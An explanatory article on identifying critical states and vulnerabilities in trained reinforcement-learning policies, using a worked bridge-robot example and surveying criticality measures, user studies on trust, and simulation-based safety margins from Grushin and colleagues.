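# Critical States and Policy Vulnerabilities in Trained Reinforcement Learning Agents

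## Trained policies, the states they visit and the ways they fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Such agents have beaten champions at Go, and researchers use them to control robots and drive cars.

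Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on what the agent observes. Anyone who wants to use the policy has to find out where it fails. One run can contain thousands of decisions, and most of them hardly matter, but a few matter a great deal. A robot that pauses in an empty corridor, for example, loses only a little time. Researchers call a state critical if the choice of action there has a large effect on the outcome, though they disagree about how to measure the effect. States also differ in how easily a faulty sensor or an attacker can push the policy into a different action. A state can be critical without being easy to disrupt in this way, and vice versa.

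### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical description of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. Time runs in steps. At each step the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, is in some state *s*. The agent takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a next state *s′* and gives out a reward *r*. One function describes how the environment behaves:

p(s′, r | s, a) = the probability of next state s′ and reward r, given state s and action a

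"Markov" means that earlier states and actions do not appear in the formula, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook (2018), gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans and has two states, battery high and battery low. The risk of searching for cans depends on the state. The robot can always search safely with a high battery, but with a low one it may run flat and have to be rescued, which gives a reward of −3.

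A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state:

π(a | s) = the probability of choosing action a in state s

Testers often study a deterministic policy, which always gives the same action for the same input. The input is an observation rather than the state itself, and it may be incomplete or wrong. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. A picture of a door could come from several places in the maze, each of which calls for a different action. This difference between state and observation matters for testing because a tester can falsify the observation without changing the true state.

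The policy also determines which states the agent reaches. The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of each action under the policy and each response from the environment. If the policy never takes a particular action in a particular state, any run that includes that action in that state has probability zero. Records of ordinary runs therefore contain no direct evidence of what would have happened next.

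The return is the total reward from a given step to the end of an episode, an episode being one complete run such as a game or a trip across a room:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + Rₜ₊₃ + … (up to the last reward of the episode)

Many systems discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end, and it favours reaching the goal quickly. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Discounting also affects which mistakes look serious. If a robot makes ten decisions a second and γ is 0.95, it looks about two seconds ahead. A 10-point penalty for an accident ten seconds after the decision that caused it then lowers the return at that decision by only about 0.06. If every episode ends, γ can be set to 1, which removes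 discounting.

The last definition is the action value, or Q:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | state s and action a at step t, policy π from then on]

E stands for the average over any randomness. Q measures the effect of a single departure from the policy, after which the agent goes back to following it, so the gap between two action values in the same state is the expected loss in return from taking the worse action once.

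### The bridge example

A robot passes through Floor, Bridge and Junction, in that order. In each place it has two actions, keep and turn, and there is no discounting.

At Floor, both actions lead to Bridge, but turn gives a reward of −1. On Bridge, keep leads to Junction, while turn sends the robot over the edge, which gives −10 and ends the episode. At Junction, keep gives 10 and turn gives 0, and the episode ends either way. The trained policy always chooses keep, and its return is 10.

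The action values are easiest to work out backwards. At Junction they are the final rewards, 10 for keep and 0 for turn. On Bridge, keep gives no immediate reward but leads to the 10 at Junction, so it is worth 10, while turn is worth −10. At Floor, keep is again worth 10, and turn is worth 9 because the robot loses 1 and then continues as usual.

Somebody who watched this robot for a year would see a return of 10 every time. The policy never takes the actions with values 9, −10 and 0, so a tester has to know the rules of the environment or interfere with the run to learn those values.

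### Why a good average is not enough

The standard way to evaluate an agent is to run it many times from randomly drawn starts and average the returns. Suppose one version of the robot turns needlessly at Floor in one episode out of 50, losing 1 point each time, and another turns on Bridge in one episode out of 1,000, falling off and losing 20 points. Each fault lowers the average return by 0.02, so both robots average 9.98, and the average doesn't show that only the second one falls off the bridge.

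That comparison assumes that the average is accurate, but it often is not when failures are rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, pointed out that confidence in a failure rate below ε requires at least 1/ε episodes. They gave the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To check by random testing that its car is better than no car, the company would have to drive at least 100 million miles. In their experiments, one simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it on 300,000 random episodes, about as many as its training took, would still have missed the fault roughly 6.5 per cent of the time.

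Random sampling remains a common first check. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, began with 1,000 random configurations for each agent, which was enough to measure failure rates of 1.1 to 7.2 per cent. The same number would almost certainly have revealed no failures in the humanoid.

Even when a failure turns up in the sample, the return doesn't show which decision caused it, because the return is one number for a whole episode. That decision may have come many steps before the crash. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that the effects of deliberate attacks may take several steps to appear. To find the decision responsible, a tester has to change something and see what follows.

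### What a tester can change

Wu and colleagues classify attacks by whether they disturb the state or observation, the action, the reward or the model itself. Not all of these apply to a policy that has finished training, because rewards no longer shape its behaviour and altering the network would produce a different policy from the one under test. The remaining targets are the observation the agent receives, the action it executes and the conditions in which an episode starts.

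A tester can give the policy a false observation while leaving the world unchanged. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a testing tool of that name, describes a spacecraft whose altimeter reads too high, so the agent fires its thrusters late and crashes. The false reading can do harm only through the agent's choices. If the policy picks the same action anyway, the reading has no effect at that step, though an agent with a memory may still carry the error forward.

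A crude test of this sort only requires a way to intercept the sensor data. Finding the most damaging false reading is harder, but it helps to have access to the network's weights, which is called white-box access (with black-box access, the weights are hidden). A tester can use the weights to compute a gradient, which measures how fast the network's output changes as each input number changes, and then shift the input in the most harmful direction. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, rate gradient attacks as the greatest threat to a network when the attacker has white-box access.

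A black-box tester who can submit inputs and read the network's output scores can estimate the gradient by nudging each input number up and then down. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) reports that this takes 2n queries for an input of n numbers. A single estimate for a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image therefore takes 20,000 queries, and the paper describes the plain method as too slow to use while an agent runs. *Delta*, the method in *Learning from the Test* (2026), needs only records of states, actions and rewards, so it can be used on a proprietary agent, but it assumes that both the policy and the environment are deterministic.

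A tester can change the action by letting the policy choose and then carrying out something else. This can also happen outside a laboratory. Xiao and colleagues mention tampering with the wireless signal between a control centre and a robot's motors. Testers replace an action to learn how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. On Bridge, forcing the robot to turn gives −10 whatever the network computed, so the result doesn't show how likely the policy is to make that mistake by itself.

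A tester can replace an agent's action without access to the policy's weights, as long as they control what passes from the policy to the environment. To measure properly how much the replacement lowers the return, the tester must run both actions from the same state, so the simulator must be able to return to that state. If the simulator can only restart from the beginning but has no randomness, repeating the same actions will reach the same state. If it has randomness, the tester needs to restore a saved state and average over many runs from it. With a real robot that has gone over an edge, the tester can't go back to the earlier state to try the other action.

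A tester can set the **starting conditions** and then let the agent run alone, with its observations and actions unaltered. For the driving simulator CARLA, Kang and colleagues describe a start with 66 numbers, which cover the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Changes to the physics, such as a slippery road or a robot with its weight in a different place, also count as starting conditions if the tester sets them before the run. If the task was possible from that start, any failure comes from the policy.

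This kind of test does not require access to the policy's weights. In Uesato and colleagues' formal set-up, the tester chooses the initial condition and observes only whether the run ended in failure. The tester does need a simulator that allows initial conditions to be set, and Gross and colleagues note that most environment interfaces do not. Gimitest gets around this by attaching its own code to the two functions that such simulators generally share: "reset", which starts an episode, and "step", which carries out an action. The attached code also lets a tester distort observations during a run.

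These tests give quite different impressions of the same policy in the bridge example. The robot chooses keep every time and earns 10 whether it starts at Floor, Bridge or Junction, so a search over those starting places finds no fault. Replacing its actions reveals the drop beside the bridge. Whether a bad sensor could send the robot over that drop depends on how much higher the network scores keep than the other actions.

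### How firmly the robot prefers to keep

The last layer of the robot's network produces one number for each action, its logit. A higher logit means a stronger preference. If a designer wants probabilities, a standard formula called softmax makes each action's probability proportional to *e* raised to its logit, which means that with two actions only the difference between the logits counts. This policy simply takes the action with the higher logit. The differences, together with the action values, are:

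| State | Q of keep | Q of turn | Logit of keep minus logit of turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 10 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Bridge | 10 | −10 | 3 |
| Junction | 10 | 0 | 0.2 |

Logits and action values are different quantities. Some agents choose actions by comparing estimates of Q, but this robot's network learned its logits directly, so the differences between them need not reflect differences in action value. At Junction, the logit for keep is only 0.2 higher than the logit for the alternative, although keep is worth 10 points more. If the logits were converted to probabilities, keep would have a probability of about 55 per cent at Junction and 95 per cent on Bridge.

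This example assumes that a sensor error can lower the preference for "keep" by the size of the error, so an error of 0.05 takes 0.05 off the difference in the last column. Once the error exceeds the whole difference, the robot turns. Real networks are seldom this regular, since the same error may change the logits a lot in one state and hardly at all in another, but the simple rule makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

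In the table, a wrong action does the most damage on Bridge, where the robot loses 20 points. A wrong action is easiest to cause at Floor, where any error above 0.1 is enough, but there the robot loses only one point.

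## Critical states defined by the agent's own action preferences

Many trained agents compute an estimated value for each available action or a probability of choosing it. The oldest definitions of a critical state use only these numbers. A state counts as critical if the agent rates one action far above another.

### The action-value gap

The simplest measure is the difference between the highest and the lowest action value in a state:

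I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

I stands for importance. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used this gap to decide when a trained agent should tell a beginner which action to take in a game. They took the measure from a 1996 thesis by J. A. Clouse, who had used it to estimate a learner's confidence. The trained agent could give advice only a fixed number of times. In Pac-Man the limit was 1,000, about half the number of steps in one well-played game.

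When teacher and student used the same learning algorithm and the same description of the game, saving the advice for states with a large gap worked slightly but consistently better than using it all at the start. Teachers did better still if they also knew what the student was about to do and gave advice only when that action was wrong. The gap measures how much harm a mistake would do, but even where that harm is large, advice is wasted on a student who was going to choose correctly anyway.

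*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses the same formula to show people how an agent behaves without making them watch it for hours. Its algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, runs the agent through 50 simulated games, computes the gap at every step, and cuts a short clip around each of the five states with the largest gaps, keeping the clips some distance apart. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each candidate with the most similar state already in the summary to avoid filling the video with nearly identical clips, such as repeated escapes from a ghost.

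Amir and Amir tested the videos with three Pac-Man agents of different skill, which averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched videos of two agents at a time and picked one to play on their behalf. They earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. The odds of picking the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly chosen clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat the basic version on the hardest pair, the two weaker agents.

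Researchers still use these summaries as a point of comparison. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists HIGHLIGHTS among the ways to summarise a policy, alongside plain sets of critical states. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos with summaries that a language model wrote from logs of the agent's behaviour. Participants preferred the written summaries, and identified agents from them at least as well as from the videos.

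### Averages, probabilities and entropy

The gap depends on only two actions, which can mislead when there are many. A car with 200 possible steering angles may nearly always have one that would cause a crash. Amir and Amir themselves warn that the measure might not make sense in such cases, because the agent will never consider the worst action. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, replaced the lowest value with the average:

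A state is critical if max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The tester chooses the threshold t. Suppose a state has ten actions, nine worth 10 points and one worth −10. The gap is 20, but the average is 8, so the new measure is only 2. If instead one action is worth 10 and the other nine are worth −10, the gap is still 20, but the new measure is 18. The second state is much more dangerous for an agent that picks at random, and only the new measure reflects this.

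In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) subtracted an agent's lowest action probability from its highest to find the best moments to attack it. They reasoned that a strong preference for one action means that the action matters. This measure can be used directly on agents that produce only action probabilities. For agents with action values, they first converted the values to probabilities with softmax.

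Huang and colleagues used entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s), summed over all actions a

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action, and it is highest if every action is equally likely, which with two actions gives ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Under the entropy rule, a state is critical if H(s) is below a threshold. (*CARL*, a 2025 method for language-model agents, uses the opposite rule, with high entropy as the mark of a critical state.)

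Low entropy is a sign of importance only if the policy acts randomly where the choice doesn't matter. Ordinary training doesn't reward this randomness, and it can produce a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one action in every state, which makes every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus of α × H(s) to the reward at each step, where α sets the size of the bonus. This encourages the policy to act randomly where doing so barely lowers return, but not where a random action would lower it a lot.

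When the reward includes an entropy bonus weighted by α, the optimal policy's logits for two actions differ by the difference in their action values divided by α, provided that the action values include future entropy bonuses. A real network only approximates this relationship. Huang and colleagues found in practice that action values were a more reliable basis than entropy for identifying critical states, because a policy may gain entropy by exploiting quirks of its environment. For instance, if a simulator reduces every steering command above 1 to 1, a policy can spread its commands over a range above 1 and have high entropy while always steering the same way.

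### The bridge example, computed twice

For the bridge robot, a tester can compute these measures from the exact action values or from the network's logits, converted into probabilities with softmax.

| State | Action-value gap | Probability of keep | Gap between probabilities | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Bridge | 20 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Junction | 10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

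On the exact values, Bridge is the most critical state and Junction is half as critical, while Floor hardly matters. (With only two actions, the highest value minus the average is always half the gap, so that measure gives 0.5, 10 and 5 and ranks the states in the same way.)

The network's outputs identify Bridge just as clearly, but they barely distinguish Junction from Floor. A tester who called a state critical when the probability gap exceeded 0.5, or when the entropy fell below 0.5, would catch Bridge and miss Junction, where a wrong action loses 10 points. Junction ranks slightly above Floor, so a threshold of 0.07 on the probability gap would separate them, but choosing that threshold requires already knowing which states are critical. If the logit difference at Floor had been 0.3 instead of 0.1, Floor would have ranked above Junction.

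Maximum-entropy training would have helped this robot if it had worked perfectly. With α at 10, the ideal logit difference is 1/10 = 0.1 at Floor and 10/10 = 1 at Junction. The robot's actual difference matches the ideal at Floor but is only 0.2 at Junction. A difference of 1 would have lowered the entropy at Junction to 0.58 nats, enough to distinguish it from Floor.

### Whether critical states help people judge a policy

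Huang and colleagues tested whether people who see a policy's critical states make better decisions about using it. In their first study, 72 people recruited online answered questions about the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit back a ball. The researchers assembled five sets of states by hand, without using a trained policy. Each set contained at most one error, and the researchers told participants that these were the states the policy treated as critical.

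One set of states was correct. Another left out a state in which the ball was about to pass the paddle, and two more included a state in which the move mattered little or not at all. The fifth contained a critical state in which the policy made the wrong move. A sixth group saw no states and read only that "this policy wins in 95% of cases". Participants then rated their trust in the policy and decided whether they would take over the controls in each of six positions. They had agreed beforehand that only two of the six were critical.

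The wrong move strongly reduced people's trust in the policy and their willingness to deploy it, and it made them think the policy needed more help. All three effects were statistically significant. A missing or extra state did not significantly worsen any of these ratings. Participants who saw such errors tended to take control more often in the two critical positions, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11, above the usual 0.05 threshold). Even among those who saw the correct set, almost half took over in critical positions that the policy could handle.

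The second study used two real policies, which Huang and colleagues trained to steer a simulated car past slower traffic, one for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. Their average crash rates were similar, at one per 700 steps for the first and one per 640 for the second, but the second failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first had mastered. Each of the 60 participants saw both policies in one of three ways: ten critical states per policy, a one-minute recording of ordinary driving, or the policy's actions in randomly chosen states. To choose the ten critical states, the researchers ran each policy for 10,000 steps, sorted the most critical tenth of the states into ten groups of similar states, and took the most critical one from each group.

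People who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the weaker policy than from the better one, a distinction neither of the other groups made. They also rated the better policy as more trustworthy, but not significantly so. They were less inclined than the other two groups to take control from either policy. The weaker policy could not handle two of the test positions, so some of this extra trust was misplaced.

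Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) later reported less encouraging results in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*. They trained an agent to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid, then asked people which of three videos showed what it would do from a different room, where it usually failed. Guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. People who had watched ten runs containing the agent's lowest-entropy states were right 14.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for those who had watched random runs and 36.4 per cent for those who had watched the agent start from all over the grid.

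Each group had only ten people, but the poor result is easy to explain. A list of critical states can only cover situations that occur in the runs it comes from, and these runs all began in the familiar room and never entered the room used in the test. Frost and colleagues also noticed that many participants assumed that an agent that does well in one place will do well everywhere.

### What the numbers mean and where they come from

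Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) object in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* that such measures are hard to interpret even when they are right. An operator cannot tell from a probability gap of 0.91 on Bridge, or an entropy of 0.19 nats, whether a mistake would scratch the robot or destroy it. The objection applies only partly to the action-value gap, which is measured in units of reward. But that gap is still the network's estimate, often of discounted reward, in which a distant disaster may appear as a small number.

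Their other objection is that the measures can be wrong without anyone noticing, because they are calculated from the same network that is being evaluated. If an agent has not learned that red lights matter, its preferences at red lights will be weak and those states will not appear on its list of critical states. Amir and Amir had raised a similar worry in 2018, that HIGHLIGHTS may miss the states people would consider important when the agent is poor, and suggested combining the importance scores of several agents.

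An agent can score well on its task and still have this problem. Grushin and colleagues examined an agent that averaged between 20 and 21 points in Pong, where 21 is the maximum. They measured its preferences by the difference between the logarithms of its highest and lowest action probabilities, then compared them with the losses that followed when they replaced its actions with random ones. Over part of the range, the network seemed to underestimate how much the situation mattered. To play well, an agent only has to rank the right action first, and its preference for that action can be narrow, like that of the robot at Junction.

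Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism of the action-value gap in *Know your Trajectory*. In their view, a state with a large gap is less critical if the policy is nearly indifferent between several good actions, so the gap should count for more where the policy strongly prefers one action. They tried multiplying the gap by various factors. One was based on entropy and ranged from 0 for a policy with no preference to 1 for a policy certain of its action. Another used the agent's expected return to estimate how close it was to its goal.

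To compare the versions, they collected runs from throughout an agent's training in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and ranked them by average importance per step. The five runs ranked highest by the plain gap all lasted until the game's limit of 1,000 steps and averaged 117 points. The entropy factor made little difference, with an average of 121 points. Closeness to the goal did much better, with averages of 207 points and 319 steps.

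This tests whether a measure can find good runs rather than critical states. A badly flown landing also contains critical states, and a factor that shrinks with the expected return will lower the scores of states where the agent is in trouble. The entropy factor causes a different problem in the bridge example. It multiplies the gap by about 0.72 at Bridge but by only 0.007 at Junction, where the network is nearly undecided. Junction's score therefore falls from half of Bridge's to about one two-hundredth, although the loss in return from a wrong action there has not changed.

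### How measured criticality can fade during training

Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found, in *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that an agent's preferences can become a worse guide to which states are critical as it learns, even while its performance stays good. They measured the variance of the estimated action values in a state, which, like the gap, is zero when all actions are worth the same.

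The first experiment used a maze in which the agent must pass through a narrow gap between two cliffs. The gap is 0.3 units high and the agent moves 0.5 units at a time, so a step up or down inside the gap always takes it over a cliff, which gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10. The agents learned by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value of each action. With probability ε the agent explores by taking a random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate. For five agents, ε shrank on a fixed schedule, and for another five it shrank only when the average reward exceeded its previous best.

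Both groups learned the maze about equally well, and their rewards levelled off after around 1,200 episodes. The researchers mapped the measured criticality across the maze at several points in training. The narrow gap continued to stand out with the adaptive schedule, but with the fixed schedule it stood out early and later faded, which they call unlearning. The fading reflected a change in the network's estimate of the danger. The gap itself remained just as dangerous, since an agent that would otherwise have reached the goal still lost 11 points, before discounting, by stepping over the cliff.

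The same thing happened in a motorway driving simulator. The researchers built four tight traffic situations by hand and measured criticality in each throughout training. Under the fixed schedule, criticality rose for roughly the first 1,000 episodes and then declined in all four, even as the agents' rewards kept improving. Under the adaptive schedule, it held steady or grew in three situations and declined in the fourth after about 1,500 episodes.

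Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. They hypothesize that an agent has to visit critical states often enough and try a suitable variety of actions there, including wrong ones. In the maze, both groups entered the gap about 6,000 times, so the number of visits can't explain the difference, but the actions they took there differed. The adaptive group mostly moved left and right, which kept the agents alive and made their episodes longer. The fixed group spread its choices more evenly and kept trying the fatal steps up and down until about episode 750.

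Too little experience of mistakes doesn't easily explain this result, since the agents that lost track of the danger had more experience of mistakes. The random-action rate in the maze also fell faster under the adaptive schedule. The experiments are good evidence that the exploration schedule matters, but they don't establish which aspect of it is responsible. The researchers say that the best strategy may depend on the environment, and that a high variance may reflect uncertainty in the network's estimates rather than criticality.

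They also did not test whether the agents with faded criticality were more likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions. Huang and colleagues had asked in 2018 whether people should trust a policy that performs well but has the wrong critical states. They suspected not, because such a policy has probably missed something about the task and will fail somewhere outside its training.

### What the measures cost

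These measures are still worth using because they take almost no extra computation. An agent already has to compute its action values or probabilities to act, so a tester only has to subtract one number from another or add up a short sum. Huang and colleagues point out that this works on a black-box policy as long as its outputs are visible. A person supervising several drones could have a live reading for each and watch the drone with the highest.

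Simulating the damage from a wrong action is generally too slow to do while an agent operates, and many real robots have no accurate simulator. Grushin and colleagues therefore first calibrate the faster measure against simulated losses, then use it during operation.

Huang and colleagues make use of the fact that the numbers reflect the network's own judgement. They want a person to see which states the policy treats as critical, because an error in the list is a reason not to deploy the policy. For the bridge robot, the list would contain only Bridge, and a reviewer who knew the task could ask why Junction was missing. But the reviewer would have to notice the omission, and in the Pong study a missing state did not significantly reduce people's trust in the policy.

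## Critical states defined by the cost of a wrong action

An agent's preferences can mislead about how much loss a mistake would cause, so Grushin and colleagues measure that loss in a simulator, using a framework they published in full in 2024. The results let an operator estimate, while the agent is running, how many consecutive random actions it could take before the expected loss became unacceptable.

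### True criticality

True criticality is the return that an agent can expect to lose if random actions replace its own for n consecutive steps, starting at step t:

c(t, n) = E[R | policy π throughout] − E[R | random actions for n steps, then π again]

R is the discounted return from step t onwards. Each random action is a uniform draw from all available actions, including the one the policy would have chosen, so with two actions half of the replacements change nothing. The loss is in units of reward, which an operator can interpret if the reward stands for something concrete, such as points in a game or hours of delay.

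If the bridge robot takes one random action at Floor, its return is 10 or 9 with equal probability, so the random action lowers the return by 0.5 on average. On Bridge the return is 10 or −10, an average loss of 10, and at Junction it is 10 or 0, an average loss of 5. Each loss equals the highest action value minus the average action value, as it always does when the policy picks the best action. Huang and colleagues took that difference from the network's estimates, whereas Grushin and colleagues measure it by simulation.

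Two random actions starting at Floor cost 10.5, with 0.5 from the action at Floor and 10 from the one on Bridge. With three, the robot also acts randomly at Junction, which it reaches half the time. This adds 2.5 and brings the cost to 13.

| Starting state | One random action | Two | Three | Safety margin at tolerance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.5 | 10.5 | 13 | 1 |
| Bridge | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
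| Junction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Floor is the least critical state if n is 1 and the most critical if n is 3. A small n suits a tester worried about a single slip, and a large n suits one worried about a controller that fails and takes a while to recover. A large n also gives earlier warning, but it makes the dangerous decision harder to locate. For example, most of the 13 points at Floor come from what the robot does on Bridge.

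The safety margin in the last column is the largest number of consecutive random actions for which the expected loss stays within a user-chosen tolerance ζ (zeta). The loss must also stay within ζ for every smaller number. At Floor, the expected loss is less than 1 point after one random action and more than 1 after two, so the margin is 1. Bridge and Junction both have a margin of 0, although a mistake on Bridge loses twice as many points. A tolerance of 5 would give them different margins, because the loss at Junction never exceeds 5 and the margin there would have no limit.

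The tolerance applies to the average loss. With a tolerance of 10, Bridge has a margin of 1, even though one random action there leads to a loss of either 0 or 20 points. Someone who must avoid even a single fall has to set the tolerance well below the loss from a fall.

### Estimating the loss by simulation

An exact calculation has to cover every possible sequence of random actions. An agent with six actions has about 2.8 trillion sequences of length 16, so Grushin and colleagues take a sample:

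1. Run the agent normally up to step t and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the agent continue for h steps and add up its discounted reward.
3. Go back to the saved state, take n random actions, return control to the policy, and add up the discounted reward over the same h steps.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and subtract the average from the total in step 2.

If the environment is random, step 2 also needs repeating.

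Stopping after h steps saves time but leaves out any later losses. Suppose the random actions lower the reward by the same expected amount at every later step. Discounting gives the loss k steps later a weight of γᵏ, and the share of the total that falls after the cut-off is then γʰ. Setting this share equal to the allowed error ε gives the rule:

h = ⌈log_γ ε⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For γ = 0.99 and an error of 5 per cent, the logarithm is 298.07, so the simulation must run for 299 steps. Grushin and colleagues allowed an error of 1 per cent in their experiments, which requires 459 steps.

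Real losses are rarely spread so evenly. If the whole loss from a mistake arrives 500 steps later, a 459-step simulation will not include it. Discounting limits the resulting error in the estimate, since a 100-point penalty at that distance counts for only 0.66 points. A user who cares about the full 100 points would need a higher γ, but the agent learned to maximise the discounted return, and Grushin and colleagues consider it unfair to judge the agent by the undiscounted return.

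The number of repetitions depends on how much the losses vary. After each trial, the program computes

t* × s / √N

where N is the number of trials so far, s is the standard deviation of the losses and t* is a constant close to 2 for 95 per cent confidence. It stops once the result falls to 0.2, with a minimum of ten trials. At Floor, where a random action costs 0 or 1, this takes about 25 trials. On Bridge, where it costs 0 or 20, it takes about 9,600.

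This rule assumes that the losses roughly follow a normal distribution, but losses from rare disasters do not. If one action in 20 is fatal and the others cause no loss, ten trials with n = 1 will include no fatal action about 60 per cent of the time. The standard deviation is then zero, so the program stops and reports that the true criticality is zero.

### From a proxy to a safety margin

While the agent is running, Grushin and colleagues use a proxy criticality, which depends only on what the agent has observed so far and, optionally, on n. The proxy need not be accurate, but it should tend to rise with true criticality. They tested two training algorithms, A3C from 2016 and APE-X from 2018. APE-X learns action values, so its proxy is the action-value gap. A3C learns action probabilities, so its proxy is the gap between the highest and lowest log probability.

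To relate proxy values to lost reward, they ran 1,000 episodes for each agent and picked one step from each. They recorded the proxy at that step and estimated the true criticality for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. In half of the episodes they picked the step at random. In the other half they picked the step whose proxy value was furthest from all those already chosen, because most steps have a low proxy value and random picks alone would have produced few high ones. The random half is still needed because it is the main source of cases in which the proxy is low but the loss is large.

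For each n, the pairs form a scatter plot with the proxy on the horizontal axis and the measured loss on the vertical. Grushin and colleagues drop the 5 per cent of points with the highest proxy values, which are too sparse to give reliable estimates. They then use kernel density estimation, which replaces each remaining point with a small bell-shaped hump and adds the humps together. A vertical slice through the result, rescaled to sum to 1, estimates the distribution of losses at one proxy value. From each slice they take the 95th percentile, the loss that 95 per cent of situations with that proxy value should not exceed. Wherever this percentile would fall as the proxy rises, they keep it at its earlier level, so that a higher proxy never gives a larger margin.

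The safety margin is the largest tested number of random actions for which the chosen percentile of the loss stays within the tolerance. Suppose that at some proxy value the 95th percentile of the loss is 0.2 for one random action, 0.4 for two, 0.9 for four and 1.6 for eight. With a tolerance of 0.5 the margin is 2, and with a tolerance of 1 it is 4. A running agent only needs to look up the margin in a precomputed table. Collecting the data for four agents took about a week on one desktop machine, but computing the margins from it takes seconds.

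A proxy gives a false positive when its value is high at a step where a mistake would barely lower the agent's score, and a false negative when its value is low at a step where a mistake would lower the score a lot. Researchers had usually tested proxies by disturbing the agent at the steps with the highest values and checking whether its score fell. This test reveals false positives but not false negatives, because it doesn't disturb the agent at steps with low values.

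In the safety-margin method, false negatives raise the 95th percentile at low proxy values, which shrinks the margins there and makes safe situations look dangerous. But if false negatives make up less than 5 per cent of situations at some proxy value, the percentile can stay low, and the margin will be too large for those situations. In an episode of 2,000 steps, a 95 per cent guarantee allows about 100 steps at which the expected loss exceeds the tolerance. Users who cannot accept this can choose the 99th percentile, though estimating it reliably takes more data.

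### Results in Pong and Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues used each algorithm to train one agent on Pong and another on Beamrider, a game in which the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemy ships. The Pong agents played nearly perfectly. The Beamrider agents averaged about 7,000 points, an intermediate score.

For the A3C agent in Beamrider, a single random action made little difference unless the proxy was above 5, but sixteen in a row had a noticeable effect even when the proxy was as low as 1. The losses were widely scattered around this trend, and many situations with high proxy values had a true criticality close to zero. The safety margins still fell fairly steadily as the proxy rose, because they depend on the upper edge of the scatter.

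Grushin and colleagues checked the percentiles by computing them from 800 of the samples, again without the top 5 per cent, and testing them on the other 200. If the method works, the measured loss should stay at or below the predicted percentile in 95 per cent of the test cases. Across the six values of n, it did so in 94 to 95.5 per cent of cases for the APE-X agent in Beamrider and 94.5 to 97.5 per cent for the A3C agent. In Pong, the ranges were 93 to 97.5 per cent for APE-X and 97 to 100 per cent for A3C.

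The lowest figure, 93 per cent, means 14 misses in 200 against a target of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The A3C agent in Pong has the opposite problem, with percentiles that are too high and therefore margins that are smaller than necessary. One likely reason is that smoothing mixes in losses from neighbouring situations with higher proxy values.

These figures are averages over all the test cases, and the percentiles may be less accurate for particular proxy values. Grushin and colleagues estimated that where data are sparse, each percentile is based on the equivalent of only 35 to 51 samples and could be off by 8 to 10 percentage points. They consider this estimate rough and rely instead on the test with held-out samples.

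Surprisingly, the APE-X agent's 95th percentile of loss in Pong was usually lower after 32 random actions than after 16, and at some high proxy values it was also lower than after 8. The agent could remain "confused" after the random actions ended and lose a second point while back under its own control. In some cases, losing a second point was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

An irregularity like this can lead to an unsafe margin if the tester skips some values of n. Suppose the loss is within the tolerance for 1, 2 and 4 random actions but exceeds it for 3. A tester who tries only 1, 2 and 4 will report a margin of 4, although the correct margin is 2. Trying every value from 1 to 32 prevents this but takes more computation.

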